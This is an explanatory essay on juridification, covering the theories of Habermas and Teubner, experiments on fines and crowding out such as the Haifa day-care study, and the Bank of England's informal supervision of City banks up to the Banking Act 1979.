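# Juridification: how written rules with sanctions replace informal norms in banking, finance and AI safety

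## What juridification is and how a written rule can change conduct

Juridification is the process by which conduct once governed by informal norms comes under written rules, with formal sanctions for breaking them and legal ways of settling disputes. The word translates the German *Verrechtlichung*. Lawyers, sociologists and political scientists use it in senses that only partly overlap. Banks and financial markets have gone through the process several times in the past half century, and AI developers have been going through it since governments began writing developers' voluntary safety promises into law.

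An informal norm is a shared expectation about conduct that rests on reputation, peer pressure or conscience and carries no legal penalty. A dealer follows one when he honours a price he quoted over the telephone, even though the market has since moved against him. Codification means putting such a norm into an authoritative written text, with or without legal force. A trade association that prints its members' customs in a booklet has codified them, but juridification begins only when somebody can formally penalise a member for breaking them. The Swedish doctoral thesis *Förrättsligande* describes the change as a shift in discourse, in which people start to treat as a legal matter something they used to discuss as a question of ethics, culture or economics. In a meeting about a doubtful deal, for example, bankers might stop asking whether clients would think it fair and start asking whether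 the lawyers will allow it.

### From Kirchheimer to Habermas

The term "juridification" began as a criticism. According to Tosel, in *State, Law and Institutions*, the German legal and political theorist Otto Kirchheimer first used it for labour relations in the Weimar Republic, the German state of 1919 to 1933. Disputes between workers and employers were moving into contracts and legal institutions, and Kirchheimer saw this as gradually neutralising class struggle. He feared that the working class would lose power once political conflicts were reduced to legal questions, as Aidid (2024) notes in *Juridification and Regulating the Modern Lawyer*.

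The philosopher Jürgen Habermas turned this observation about one country into a general theory in the second volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). He began by defining juridification, in a passage Aidid quotes, as a "tendency toward an increase in formal (or positive, written) law". Habermas counted four waves of it in European history, which Hallonsten (2025) summarises in *The Long March Through the Institutions and the Fifth Wave of Juridification*. First, the absolute monarchies of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries gathered political power into the state, which made it possible to regulate society by law. The constitutional states of the nineteenth century then gave individuals rights against that power. Democratic constitutions gave citizens a part in exercising it, and the welfare states of the twentieth century added legal claims to material support.

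Habermas thought the last wave also did harm. He divided society into the "lifeworld" of family, neighbourhood and public discussion, where people coordinate by talking to each other, and the "system" of markets and administration, where they coordinate through money and power. Welfare law protects people, but it does so by turning them into clients of an office and their needs into standard cases with a cash value. He suggested that a legal pension may even make the people around a pensioner less willing to help.

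Habermas distinguished law as an institution from law as a medium to separate benign juridification from harmful juridification. In Tosel's account, a legal institution sets binding rules, backed by state sanctions, for conduct that people already judge in moral terms, so it needs a moral justification. Law as a medium works with money and power to organise areas of action that exist only in legal form, and it needs no justification beyond correct procedure.

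A ban on fraud looks like the institutional kind, since people thought it wrong to lie for gain long before any statute. A rule that a bank must hold capital equal to 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets looks like the medium kind, since people have no moral sense that 8.0 per cent is right and 7.9 per cent is wrong. This is a loose use of Habermas, who placed the whole modern economy among the areas that law as a medium organises, and who gave up the distinction in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). The distinction is still useful here for separating written rules that reinforce an older moral norm from those that stand alone, because a penalty can erode a moral motive only where people had one.

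Other scholars reject the gloomy reading. Tosel cites the anthropologist Julia Eckert's fieldwork in urban India, where people whom the police had arrested without proper procedure learned to use the law against the officials who broke it. Sieder (2020), in *The Juridification of Politics*, describes a spectrum from juridification as domination to juridification as a resource for the weak, and thinks that the outcome depends on context. Maas (2012), in *Juridification in Europe*, observes that entrepreneurs and professionals complain that bureaucracy keeps them from their work, but also want detailed rules about their responsibilities because they may have to defend themselves in court.

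### Teubner's trilemma

Gunther Teubner, a German legal sociologist, agreed with much of Habermas's diagnosis and offered a mechanism for it. His theory takes the term autopoiesis, or self-production, from biology. As Scott summarizes it in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, law, politics and the economy are separate systems that each reproduce themselves according to their own norms. Events in one system can disturb another but can't determine how it responds. For example, lawyers classify acts as legal or illegal, while traders roughly classify them by whether they are profitable.

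Scott illustrates the difficulty with a legislature that attaches criminal penalties to a regulatory rule. A court that hears a case under the rule applies the general principles of criminal law, which require proof of intent and of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. These principles protect defendants, but they are unrelated to the legislature's reason for making the rule and often conflict with it.

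Teubner concluded that regulatory law can fail in three ways, which he called the regulatory trilemma.

- Law and the field may be indifferent to each other, so that the rule has no effect. A duty on bankers to "act with integrity" would be an example if nobody enforced it and nobody did anything differently.
- Law may damage the field by interfering with whatever keeps the field going. Loan officers who must justify each decision against a checklist may stop exercising judgement about borrowers, and then stop teaching it to their juniors.
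- The field may damage law. Teubner spoke of an "oversocialisation" of law, in which legal norms absorb so much from politics or business that they lose their own coherence. A capital rule that lets each bank calculate its requirement with its own risk model comes close to this, because the bank's modellers then supply much of the rule's content.

The trilemma is useful as a list of problems to look for, but it is poor at predicting them. Almost any disappointing regulation will fit one of the three descriptions after the fact, and the theory includes no estimate of how often each occurs. Teubner did not think failure was inevitable. He thought contract law and market exchange fit each other reasonably well in many countries because the two had developed together.

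### Five dimensions of juridification

By 1987 Teubner was complaining that the word "juridification" covered so many different things that writers had to limit its meaning before they could say anything sensible, and Aidid quotes him with approval. Aidid uses it as an umbrella term for three processes: the growth of law in volume and complexity, the growing role of courts, and the spread of law-like procedure into organisations such as companies and universities. Blichner and Molander (2005) had earlier drawn five distinctions, which separate cases in finance rather well. The definitions below follow the wording quoted by a contributor to Maas's volume; the examples are this report's own.

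| Dimension | What changes | An example from finance |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive juridification | The basic norms of a political order change so that the legal system gains competences | The Maastricht Treaty put a ban on central-bank lending to governments into European law, which gave judges a say over monetary policy |
| Law's expansion and differentiation | Law regulates a growing number of activities | Britain brought the setting of benchmark interest rates under statute in 2013 |
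| Conflict solving with reference to law | People settle more disputes by law or by pointing to it | Two banks argue over a clause in a derivatives contract where their chairmen might once have met for lunch |
| Increased judicial power | The legal system and the legal profession gain power | A bank's general counsel can veto a product that the trading desk and the risk managers both want |
| Legal framing | People come to think of themselves and others as legal subjects | A customer whom a bank turns down for a loan sees a possible breach of her rights as well as a disappointment |

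Legislation and judicial power can grow separately. When a legislature avoids an awkward subject or passes a vague statute about it, judges have to fill the gap and so gain power. Maas makes this point about subjects such as euthanasia, on which politicians have few votes to win. It applies equally to a financial statute that demands "fair" treatment without saying what that means. Counting pages of regulation therefore misses a good deal of juridification.

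### From unspoken norm to statute

Scott describes any system of control as having a standard, a way of monitoring conduct against it, and a way of correcting breaches. An unspoken norm in a small market already has all three, since everyone knows what is acceptable, gossip spreads word of a breach, and colleagues stop dealing with the offender. Codification makes these parts formal, usually one at a time.

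An industry often begins by writing its standard down, while still relying on gossip to monitor conduct and shunning to punish violations. Newcomers can then learn the norm without years of apprenticeship, and anyone can search the text for gaps.

Next, the industry may add its own sanctions, with an association giving itself the power to investigate, fine or expel members. This is self-regulation in the full sense, because the firms or their association both make the rules and enforce them. In practice, the border with public regulation is blurred. *Regulation of Hybrid Networks* (Abegg, 2006) places the Swiss banks' code of conduct on due diligence where government administration and economic self-organisation meet.

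Supervisory guidance is a regulator's published statement of what it expects from firms. Unlike a regulation, it is a form of soft law, meaning written standards that are not legally binding but that everyone expects firms to follow. A bank may lawfully depart from guidance, but it must then face the same supervisor at the next examination, and perhaps again when it wants approval for a merger. This gives guidance more weight than its legal status suggests.

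With a statute, legislators define the duty, a public authority can impose fines or bans or bring prosecutions, and courts decide what the words mean. Even then, enforcement is less strict in practice than on paper. Scott reports that socio-legal researchers have repeatedly found that monitoring is incomplete and that regulators prefer to negotiate a solution before they impose a penalty.

Not every norm passes through all of these stages or takes them in order. A scandal can turn a custom into criminal law in a couple of years. Legislators can also leave an industry code in place and add a legal backstop, a public authority that can impose penalties if self-regulation fails. Norms often move between stages because the field's membership changes. Scott gives the example of a utilities sector in which the regulator and a few firms settle matters by negotiation, with law playing a minor role.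 Liberalisation brings in new companies, the consensus breaks down, and lawyers start to draft the documents and argue the disputes. Incumbents could hurt each other by withdrawing goodwill, but that threat has little effect on a new company that never had it.

### When a firm complies

A simple inequality helps to keep the effects of codification apart. A firm complies with a norm when

gain from breach < *p* × *F* + *s* + *m*

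Here *p* is the chance that an authority detects the breach and penalises it, and *F* is the penalty, so *p* × *F* is the expected penalty. The social cost *s* is what the firm expects to lose in reputation and in the goodwill of peers and clients. The moral cost *m* is the sum it would take to overcome the reluctance of the employees and managers who would have to carry out the breach. All the terms are in money. Because *m* depends on the conscience of these people and not of the firm, which has none, it can change when the staff changes.

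Under an informal norm, *p* × *F* is zero and compliance depends entirely on *s* and *m*. Codifying the norm can strengthen it by adding deterrence, since a formal penalty makes *p* × *F* positive. A statute can also show people who had thought a practice harmless that others disapprove of it, which may raise both *s* and *m*, possibly even where enforcement is weak. Clear wording helps people who were willing to comply but didn't know what was allowed, and it lets their peers condemn a breach with more confidence because they can point to a text.

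Assurance works by reducing the gain from breach. Suppose most banks would prefer that all of them lend carefully, but each fears losing customers to the others if it alone does so. Part of the gain from breach is then protection against rivals. A rule that binds every bank removes that part, so banks may welcome it. The argument fails for a bank that would most like to lend loosely while its rivals lend carefully. Knowing that its rivals must obey makes breach more attractive to such a bank, and only the penalty deters it.

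Penalties can also weaken a norm. Crowding out occurs when a formal sanction or payment weakens people's moral or social motives for the conduct it is attached to. People may treat a fine as a price and feel that paying it settles the matter. They may also resent the distrust that a sanction implies, or conclude that the authorities have taken over something colleagues used to handle themselves. Experiments in laboratories and in the field have found crowding out, though not under all conditions. In the inequality, it appears as a fall in *m*, and sometimes in *s*, when *p* × *F* rises. The net effect on conduct depends on which change is larger.

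A fine can cause the breach it was meant to prevent, as an invented example shows. A brokerage could earn £70,000 by trading ahead of a client's large order. At first, only an informal norm discourages this. The firm's partners estimate the damage to its reputation at £30,000, and the staff's reluctance is worth £50,000. A regulator then introduces a fine, with a 10 per cent chance that a breach is detected and punished. The staff come to see the trade as a business risk, and their reluctance falls to £20,000.

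| | Informal norm only | Fine of £100,000 | Fine of £500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty, *p* × *F* | £0 | £10,000 | £50,000 |
| Social cost, *s* | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Moral cost, *m* | £50,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Total cost of breach | £80,000 | £60,000 | £100,000 |
| Gain from breach | £70,000 | £70,000 | £70,000 |
| Result | Complies | Breaches | Complies |

The small fine added £10,000 of deterrence but reduced the brokerage's reluctance to break the rule by £30,000. With the same chance of being fined, the brokerage will comply again only if the fine exceeds £200,000.

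A second brokerage is identical except that its staff never had any scruples. It breached under the informal norm because it risked only £30,000 of reputation, and it will keep breaching until the fine exceeds £400,000. If the fine is between £200,000 and £400,000, one firm complies and the other doesn't, which is the same conduct the unwritten norm produced without the expense of an enforcement apparatus. Conduct is worse than before if the fine is below £200,000, because both firms breach, and better if it is above £400,000, because both comply. The numbers are arbitrary, and the example assumes that *m* drops by the same amount whatever the size of the fine, which may be false. But it shows why the starting point matters. If hardly anyone still follows a norm, a fine has little moral cost to remove, and even a modest one is likely to help.

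Raising *F* does not always solve the problem either. In Scott's illustration, a criminal court demands more proof than a regulator would, so turning a civil fine into a criminal offence raises *F* but lowers *p*, and the expected penalty can fall.

### Conduct that the inequality misses

Once a rule is written down, firms can satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose, which is called creative compliance. A bank that must report its debt on the last day of each quarter can repay some of it the day before and borrow it back the day after. Its reports are accurate and its expected penalty is close to zero, but it carries nearly as much debt as before. The precision that helps honest firms comply also helps others find ways around the rule. A vaguer rule is harder to get around, but it leaves firms unsure what is allowed and leaves the decision to whoever interprets it.

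Even a firm that isn't trying to evade the rule may also treat the legal minimum as its target. A norm such as "keep ample reserves" influences firms whatever their level of reserves, including those that hold far more than a regulator would require. A rule that demands 8 per cent gives those firms a reason to question whether they need the rest. Average conduct can therefore get worse even as the worst firms improve.

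The American legal profession made the same change in wording when the American Bar Association adopted its Model Rules of Professional Conduct in 1983. Aidid describes how the Model Rules replaced open-ended, aspirational guidelines with narrow rules and sanctions that set minimum standards. He argues that large parts of what modern lawyers do, some of which can cause serious social harm, now fall entirely outside the profession's ethics. His evidence concerns what the rules cover, so it doesn't show whether lawyers behaved worse after 1983.

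Finally, migration occurs when an activity moves to firms or places that the rule does not cover. If the rule bars banks from making a certain kind of loan, a non-bank fund may make it instead, perhaps with money borrowed from the banks. Every bank then complies, but the risk that worried the regulator remains and is harder to see.

### Compliance and adherence

Compliance means meeting the wording of a written rule, while adherence means serving the purpose of the norm, whether or not the wording requires it. A bank that trims its debt for one day each quarter complies but does not adhere. A dealer who honours his telephone quote adheres to a norm even though no written rule requires him to. Under a well-drafted rule the two mostly coincide, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

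Of the two, compliance is much easier to measure, because the rule sets the standard, the firm files reports, and an inspector can count breaches. These counts still need careful interpretation. Recorded breaches often rise after codification simply because nobody recorded them before, and they can fall because conduct improved, inspectors looked less hard, or the activity moved elsewhere.

Adherence has no such standard to measure against. An observer must first decide what the norm was for, which the people who followed it may never have stated or agreed on. The observer then needs some idea of how firms behaved before anyone wrote the norm down, when they did not have to report on it. And any measure that a regulator adopts as a proxy for adherence becomes another requirement to comply with. Hallonsten argues that Western societies have been through a fifth wave of juridification since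 the 1960s, made up of audit, evaluation and internal bureaucracy, in which organisations put more effort into looking sound than into being sound. This historical thesis is broad and hard to test, but if it is even partly right, a growing number of satisfactory audits is weak evidence of good conduct.

Better evidence comes from behaviour that the rule does not reward. If banks cluster just above a required ratio, they are probably aiming for the minimum. Conduct between reporting dates is also informative, as is conduct in related activities that the rule does not cover and in the months after inspections stop.

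## Experiments on attaching sanctions to norms

The brokerage example assumed that a fine can make people less reluctant to break a norm. The best-known evidence for this comes from private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. The parents' contract stated the closing time but set no penalty for lateness, so punctuality depended on an informal norm.

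### The day-care fine

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals at ten of these centres over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks without a fine, six randomly chosen centres posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. They withdrew it twelve weeks later without explanation. The other four centres were the control group. The averages below come from the weekly counts in the paper.

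| Late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–8, fine | Weeks 9–16, fine | Weeks 17–20, fine withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Lateness at the fined centres more than doubled, and it did not fall after the fine ended. The 10-shekel fine was small. It would have bought 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting at 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and few parents had ever come more than half an hour late. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. They also studied only ten centres in one part of one city, and stopped counting late parents four weeks after the fine ended.

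The explanation most people remember, reflected in the paper's title, is that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they should not exploit, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy as often as they liked. In the compliance inequality, this means the moral cost *m* fell. To explain why parents didn't go back to their old habits after the fine ended, Gneezy and Rustichini had to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They found some support in another of their experiments, in which students answered IQ questions for a flat fee. Students promised a tiny extra payment for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra.

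Their other explanation is that the fine changed what parents knew about the centre, not anyone's morals. Before the fine, parents did not know what a centre would do about persistent latecomers, such as whether it would expel the child. Once the centre announced a fine of 10 shekels, parents could infer that its owner was lenient and that nothing worse would happen to them. Withdrawing the fine did not make her seem any stricter. On this account, parents already faced a vague and possibly large penalty under the informal norm, and the fine replaced it with a small, certain one.

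Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not refute either account, but the two have different implications for a regulator. If a fine erodes conscience, almost any small fine is risky. If it only reassures people about the worst that could happen, a regulator can avoid the damage by making clear that heavier measures remain available. A supervisor who publishes a schedule of modest fines without mentioning the loss of a licence might reassure banks as the centres reassured parents.

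### Penalties too small to deter

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, studied how sanctions affect the way people perceive a decision. They ran three studies of dilemmas, including a pollution scenario, in which a person gains by not cooperating while the group loses. In the first two, people cooperated less under a weak system of surveillance and sanctions than under no system. The second study suggested that this happened because participants facing a sanction tended to see the decision as a business matter, while the others tended to see it as an ethical one.

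This is closer to the "price" account of the day-care result than to the information account. Someone who sees the choice as a business decision will weigh the fine against the gain, and a weak fine will not outweigh the gain. By the same reasoning, a strong fine should work on such a person. But a scenario leaves out most of what surrounds a real decision to pollute, such as colleagues, neighbours and a budget.

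Moderate enforcement can also do damage by changing which people prosper. *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) models this with a contract between two people. The first person decides whether to enter the contract. If she stays out, each receives $0.50. If she enters, the second person can perform, which gives each $1.50, or breach. If he breaches, whether a court holds him liable is random. If it does, she still receives $1.50 and he receives $1.20. If it doesn't, she receives $0.20 and he receives $2.50.

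| Chance of liability | Her average payoff if he breaches | His average payoff if he breaches | What follows if both care only about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.33 | $2.37 | She stays out |
| 50% | $0.85 | $1.85 | She enters and he breaches |
| 90% | $1.37 | $1.33 | She enters and he performs |

Bohnet and colleagues then added some honest people, who never breach, and assumed that whichever type earns more becomes more common. When the chance of liability is 50 per cent, the first mover does better by entering than by staying out, even if she knows that her partner will cheat. She therefore has no reason to choose carefully, cheats earn $1.85 to an honest person's $1.50, and honesty dies out. At 10 per cent she does have to choose carefully, and as long as she can recognise honest partners reasonably well, they get the contracts and the cheats get none, so honesty spreads. At 90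 per cent everyone performs, and it makes no difference who is honest. With these payoffs, honesty dies out when the chance of liability is between about 23 and 77 per cent.

They tested the model on 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard, who played nine rounds for real money. In five of the six sessions, the students met a new, anonymous partner each round. The chance of liability was 10, 50 or 90 per cent for the first three rounds, depending on the session, and 10 per cent for everybody after that. In the five sessions with changing partners, the share of contracts second movers honoured under this weak enforcement rose from 41 per cent in round 4 to 77 per cent in round 9. Of the 69 second movers in those sessions, 33 switched from breaching to performing and four switched in a way the theory did not predict. In a regression, second movers were more likely to perform the longer their group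 had been under weak enforcement, and less likely if it had been under medium enforcement.

The raw counts are less favourable to weak law than the paper's title. In the three rounds with a 90 per cent chance of liability, students completed 36 of 42 possible contracts. In the last round under weak enforcement, students with changing partners completed 26 of 69, because half of the first movers stayed out. No group spent more than three rounds under middling enforcement, so the experiment cannot directly compare a long spell of it with a long spell of weak enforcement. The results also differed between the two universities. At Berkeley, students who began under middling enforcement honoured 11 of 34 contracts in the later rounds, against 31 of 38 in the group that had weak enforcement throughout. At Harvard the figures were 28 of 32 and 36 of 55, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The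 model also relies on first movers picking out honest partners, which they could not do here because partners were anonymous. The model gives a good reason to worry about middling enforcement, but this experiment provides little evidence that such enforcement drives out honesty in practice.

Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, varied both enforcement and people's belief in each other's trustworthiness, and found that trust can matter more when enforcement is strong than when it is weak. They attribute this to equilibrium selection. The same rules can support both a good and a bad pattern of behaviour, and which one people settle into depends on what they expect of each other.

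### Consent to the rule

If expectations matter that much, how a rule is made may matter as well as the size of the penalty. Tyran and Feld (2002), in *Why People Obey the Law*, tested this with 102 undergraduates at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. The students were in anonymous groups of three, and each received 20 points to keep or put into a common pot. Every point in the pot paid half a point to each of the three members, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything. But each member earned half a point more by keeping a point than by contributing it.

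A student who kept all 20 points earned 10 points more than she would have by contributing them all. The "mild law" deducted 4 points from anyone who contributed less than all 20, which is too little to deter a selfish player. The "severe law" deducted 14. The experimenters imposed the law on 42 of the students, while the other 60 voted on it within their groups. The table gives average contributions as a share of the maximum.

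| | Law imposed by the experimenters | Group voted |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30% | 22% (after rejecting the mild law) |
| Mild law, 4 points | 38% | 64% |
| Severe law, 14 points | 93% | 96% |

Contributions under the severe law were almost the same whether the experimenters imposed it or the group chose it. The mild law had little effect when the experimenters imposed it (the difference between 30 and 38 per cent was not statistically significant), but contributions were much higher when a group had adopted it.

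Acceptance of the mild law raised contributions from both those who voted for it and those who voted against it, so the effect was not simply due to cooperative people voting for the law and contributing as they would have anyway. Tyran and Feld could check this because each student had to state, before learning the result, what she would contribute for every possible outcome of the vote. Students who voted for the law contributed 62 per cent if it passed and 17 per cent if it failed. Those who voted against it contributed 68 and 23 per cent. The vote probably affected contributions by changing what each student expected from the other two. Students expected the others to contribute about a quarter of the maximum if neither had voted for a law and around 95 per cent if both had, and most people in such games contribute more when they expect others to.

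The difference between the voted and the imposed mild law is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044), and participants played a single round among strangers. The published version, Tyran and Feld's *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006), reports the same main result. *Trust and the Law* (2022), a review, describes a similar pattern across experiments, in which laws imposed by an experimenter or a single participant tend to weaken the motivation to trust, while laws adopted by referendum tend to raise cooperation. Tyran and Feld warn that rejecting a law tends to lower cooperation, and that a vote probably activates a community's existing norms more easily than it creates new ones.

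### Evidence that sanctions and laws help

Most of the experimental evidence suggests that penalties increase cooperation, although they backfired in the first few experiments. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) pooled 187 effects from 76 papers on social dilemmas, situations like the common pot in which self-interest conflicts with the group's interest. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations on average. If contributions followed a bell curve, a random person who faced punishment would cooperate more than a random person who didn't about 69 per cent of the time. Rewards had a statistically equivalent effect of 0.51 standard deviations.

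Punishment worked better when the punisher had to pay for it, perhaps because people then believed the punisher was acting for the group. It also worked better when participants stayed in the same group from round to round. Balliet and colleagues expected punishment from a central authority to work less well than punishment from fellow participants, but found no such difference.

Some weak penalties could do harm even if the average effect is positive. Balliet and colleagues also left out trust games, which are similar to the contract game that Bohnet and colleagues used. Balliet and colleagues distinguished a penalty's effectiveness from its efficiency, since monitoring and punishing people may cost more than the extra cooperation is worth.

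Laws may also help without deterring anyone, by changing what people disapprove of. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) tested this using laws that set a threshold, such as speed limits. If people think driving at 31 miles an hour is much worse than driving at 29, but see little difference between 27 and 29, the jump in disapproval probably comes from a speed limit of 30, since both increases add about the same danger. The study presented about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China with short scenarios on either side of such thresholds, and asked how others would judge the conduct. It concluded that laws can causally influence social norms. *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this with about 4,000 people online and found little sign that the effect differs by gender or race.

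In an earlier paper with the same main title, Lane and Nosenzo found that laws influenced norms often but not always, and that the strength of the effect varied between scenarios. These studies measure how people judge conduct, not how they act. They are evidence that a written threshold can raise the social cost *s* in the inequality, and perhaps *m*, for people just beyond it, but they don't measure how many of those people then comply.

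Even if a law increases disapproval of a behavior, people may do less to punish it. In an experiment by Fuster and Meier, participants could punish free riders at their own expense. When the experimenters added a private incentive for contributors, participants punished free riders less harshly, and average contributions were no higher than without the incentive. Kube and Traxler (2010), in *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement*, also found that legal sanctions partly displaced punishment by peers, but the mild law in their experiment was still beneficial overall because compliance rose and enforcement cost less.

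### When each effect appears

The size of the penalty relative to the gain explains much of the disagreement. The sanctions that increased bad behaviour were too weak to deter a person who cared only about money, or at least to deter many of the people who faced them. When the expected penalty clearly exceeded the gain, as with the 14-point deduction or the 90 per cent chance of liability, nearly everyone complied, whatever their motives.

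A weak sanction does not always do harm, however. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, the imposed mild law took only 4 points from a student who stood to gain 10 by contributing nothing, yet contributions did not fall. One plausible reason is that there was less of a norm to crowd out. The Haifa parents knew the teachers they kept waiting, while the St. Gallen students were strangers to each other and read neutral instructions in which the penalty was called a "deduction". But the experiments also differ in many other ways. A proper test would attach the same small fine to a strong norm and to a weakened one.

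Wording may matter for a similar reason. Tyran and Feld suggest that a mild penalty helps if people take it as a sign that the conduct is unacceptable, and hurts if they take it as the price of acceptable conduct. A legislature can influence how people see the penalty through the text of a rule and the debate around it. Letting people vote on a rule that binds them seems to make them more likely to see the penalty as a sign of disapproval, and it also gives them a reason to expect that others will obey.

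### From students and parents to firms

In these experiments the person who made the choice usually also collected the gain and paid the penalty. A large bank divides these roles. A trader makes the choice and receives part of the profit as a bonus, a compliance department monitors the trader, and shareholders pay the fine some years later. Rubin complains that legislators and legal scholars often rely on intuition to predict how firms respond to commands and incentives. He adds that the research on organisations that could replace this intuition contains several rival theories.

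Crowding out may be greater in firms than among parents. Part of a compliance department's job is to know what a breach would cost, so firms are already organised to make the shift from an ethical question to a business question that Tenbrunsel and Messick observed in individuals. But a firm that has worked this way for years may, like the second brokerage, already have lost the scruples that a fine would crowd out.

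The department also imposes sanctions of its own. Chui and Grieder (2019) count internal investigations among the formal systems that organisations use to detect and punish misconduct. Losing a job may be a strong penalty for a trader even when the regulator's fine is trivial for the bank. The same rule can therefore count as strongly enforced when the trader decides whether to comply, but weakly enforced when the bank does.

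Some of the findings may apply better to firms than to students. Bohnet and colleagues assumed that whichever type earns more will spread, but it is debatable whether people develop a conscience this way during a 45-minute laboratory session. The assumption fits firms in a competitive market better, because profitable firms grow, hire staff from their rivals and are imitated. Banks also deal with the same peers and the same supervisor for decades, and Balliet and colleagues found that punishment works best in lasting groups.

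The effect of consent is harder to apply to industry codes. Tyran and Feld's students voted on the rule themselves and then chose their own contributions. When a trade association adopts a code, executives or their lobbyists vote, and the employees who have to follow the code may never hear about the vote. The vote is also a less reliable sign of willingness to comply, since a bank may support a rule mainly because it hopes the rule will hurt competitors more.

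## The Bank of England and the City of London, 1973 to 2012

For generations, the banks of the City of London, Britain's financial district, answered to one supervisor, the Bank of England. No statute gave the Bank that job until 1979. Before then, both its supervision and the banks' acceptance of it were a matter of custom.

### Supervision by acquaintance

Anyone could lawfully take deposits and lend them out, but only a company that other bankers trusted could become a bank in the full sense. The Bank of England's *Supervision of banks and other deposit-taking institutions*, written in 1978, describes a "status ladder" that companies climbed as their reputation grew. A clearing bank, one of the large high-street banks that settled payments for the rest, might agree to handle a newcomer's payments. Later the Bank of England might agree to buy the company's bills at the best rate. A company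 near the top of the ladder understood that the Bank would now monitor it.

The Bank expected a bank to keep ample liquid assets, spread its loans, tell the truth about its position and do what the Governor asked. Bankers spoke of "the Governor's eyebrows" because a sign of his disapproval was usually enough to make a bank drop a plan. About fifteen people in the Bank's Discount Office monitored banks by reading annual accounts, interviewing senior managers and keeping track of each bank's reputation. They were closest to the discount houses and accepting houses, specialist firms at the centre of the money market, and held no regular discussions of the balance sheet with the big clearing banks.

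A raised eyebrow from the Governor worked without an explicit threat partly because the Bank controlled access to cash. A merchant bank earned fees by "accepting" bills, which means guaranteeing a trader's promise to pay in, say, three months. Investors paid most for bills that the Bank was willing to buy. If the Bank had stopped buying one firm's bills, investors would have paid less for them and wondered what the Bank knew about the firm. A firm in trouble might also need the Bank to lend when nobody else would.

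The Bank also had a legal power that it never used. The Bank of England Act 1946 let it make recommendations to bankers and, with the Treasury's authority, issue directions. By 1978 it had issued no directions, according to the Bank's own account of the crisis described below. In the compliance inequality, the expected legal penalty *p* × *F* was therefore close to zero, while the social cost *s* included the loss of the Bank's goodwill. Like the Haifa parents before the fine, bankers did not know exactly how much losing goodwill would hurt them, since the Bank published no scale of penalties.

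Informal agreements could be effective. In 1918 the banks agreed to seek the Treasury's approval before any further mergers. No law required this, but mergers became much rarer.

### The fringe and the lifeboat

In the later 1960s the Bank put a ceiling on each bank's lending to hold down credit. Companies that were not banks had no ceiling, so they took much of the business. The larger finance houses, which lent for things like cars and furniture, had agreed in 1965 to observe the controls voluntarily, but others refused. The Bank could have tried to bring these lenders under the 1946 Act, but it thought this would lead the public to mistake them for banks.

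Section 123 of the Companies Act 1967 allowed the Board of Trade, a government department, to certify that a company was genuinely carrying on a banking business. The certificate's one purpose was to exempt the company from the moneylending laws. Officials checked only what kind of business the company did, not how well it did it, but depositors could easily mistake the certificate for official approval.

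The Bank removed the ceilings in 1971 and expected the fringe to shrink once banks could compete freely. The fringe grew instead, because property developers wanted to borrow and the banks had more money than their usual customers needed. Banks lent the surplus through the money markets to fringe companies, which lent it on to developers, so a bank could finance loans that it would not have been respectable to make directly.

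Adherence had probably weakened among the banks too. In August 1972 the Bank told them to curb property lending, but The Property Chronicle reports that such lending rose more in the following year than in the year before. Banks' liquid assets also fell, from about a quarter of their total assets in 1965 to under 5 per cent in 1975. Neither change is clear evidence of disobedience, because the government wanted credit to be plentiful and the authorities had themselves lowered the reserve ratios in 1971.

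In November 1973 London and County Securities, a fringe company with a section 123 certificate, could not renew its deposits. Other depositors panicked. The Bank feared that the panic would spread to real banks, and on 28 December it convened a committee, which became known as the lifeboat, with the English and Scottish clearing banks. The committee lent to companies that looked solvent, had taken substantial deposits from the public and had no large institutional shareholder that ought to rescue them. The Bank bore 10 per cent of the shared risk and the clearing banks the rest.

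No law obliged the clearing banks to join the lifeboat. By August 1974 they had committed nearly £1,200 million, about 40 per cent of their combined capital and reserves, mostly to save the depositors of companies they had never regarded as proper banks. This is strong evidence that the norm of mutual support still held, but it had a limit. The clearing banks refused to go beyond £1,200 million or to put more money into companies that had clearly become insolvent, because they had duties to their own shareholders. The Bank provided further support alone, and total lifeboat support peaked at £1,285 million in March 1975. Of the 26 companies that received help, eight went into receivership or liquidation and 18 were still trading in 1978.

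### The Banking Act 1979

The Bank first responded without new legislation. In the summer of 1974 it began collecting quarterly returns from about 100 banks and some 60 other deposit-takers, and interviewing their managers about the figures. Companies that would have resisted such questions a year or two earlier now welcomed them, perhaps because supervision reassured their depositors. The supervisory staff grew from about fifteen to about seventy by 1978. The returns covered capital, liquidity, bad loans and large borrowers, so the Bank had written down much of the old norm before breaking it became punishable by prison.

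The Banking Act followed in April 1979. Nigel Lawson, then a Treasury minister, told Parliament that it would give the Bank's existing supervision a statutory basis and extend it to nearly all deposit-takers (Hansard, *Secondary banking safeguards*). Anyone who took deposits without authorisation now risked up to two years in prison.

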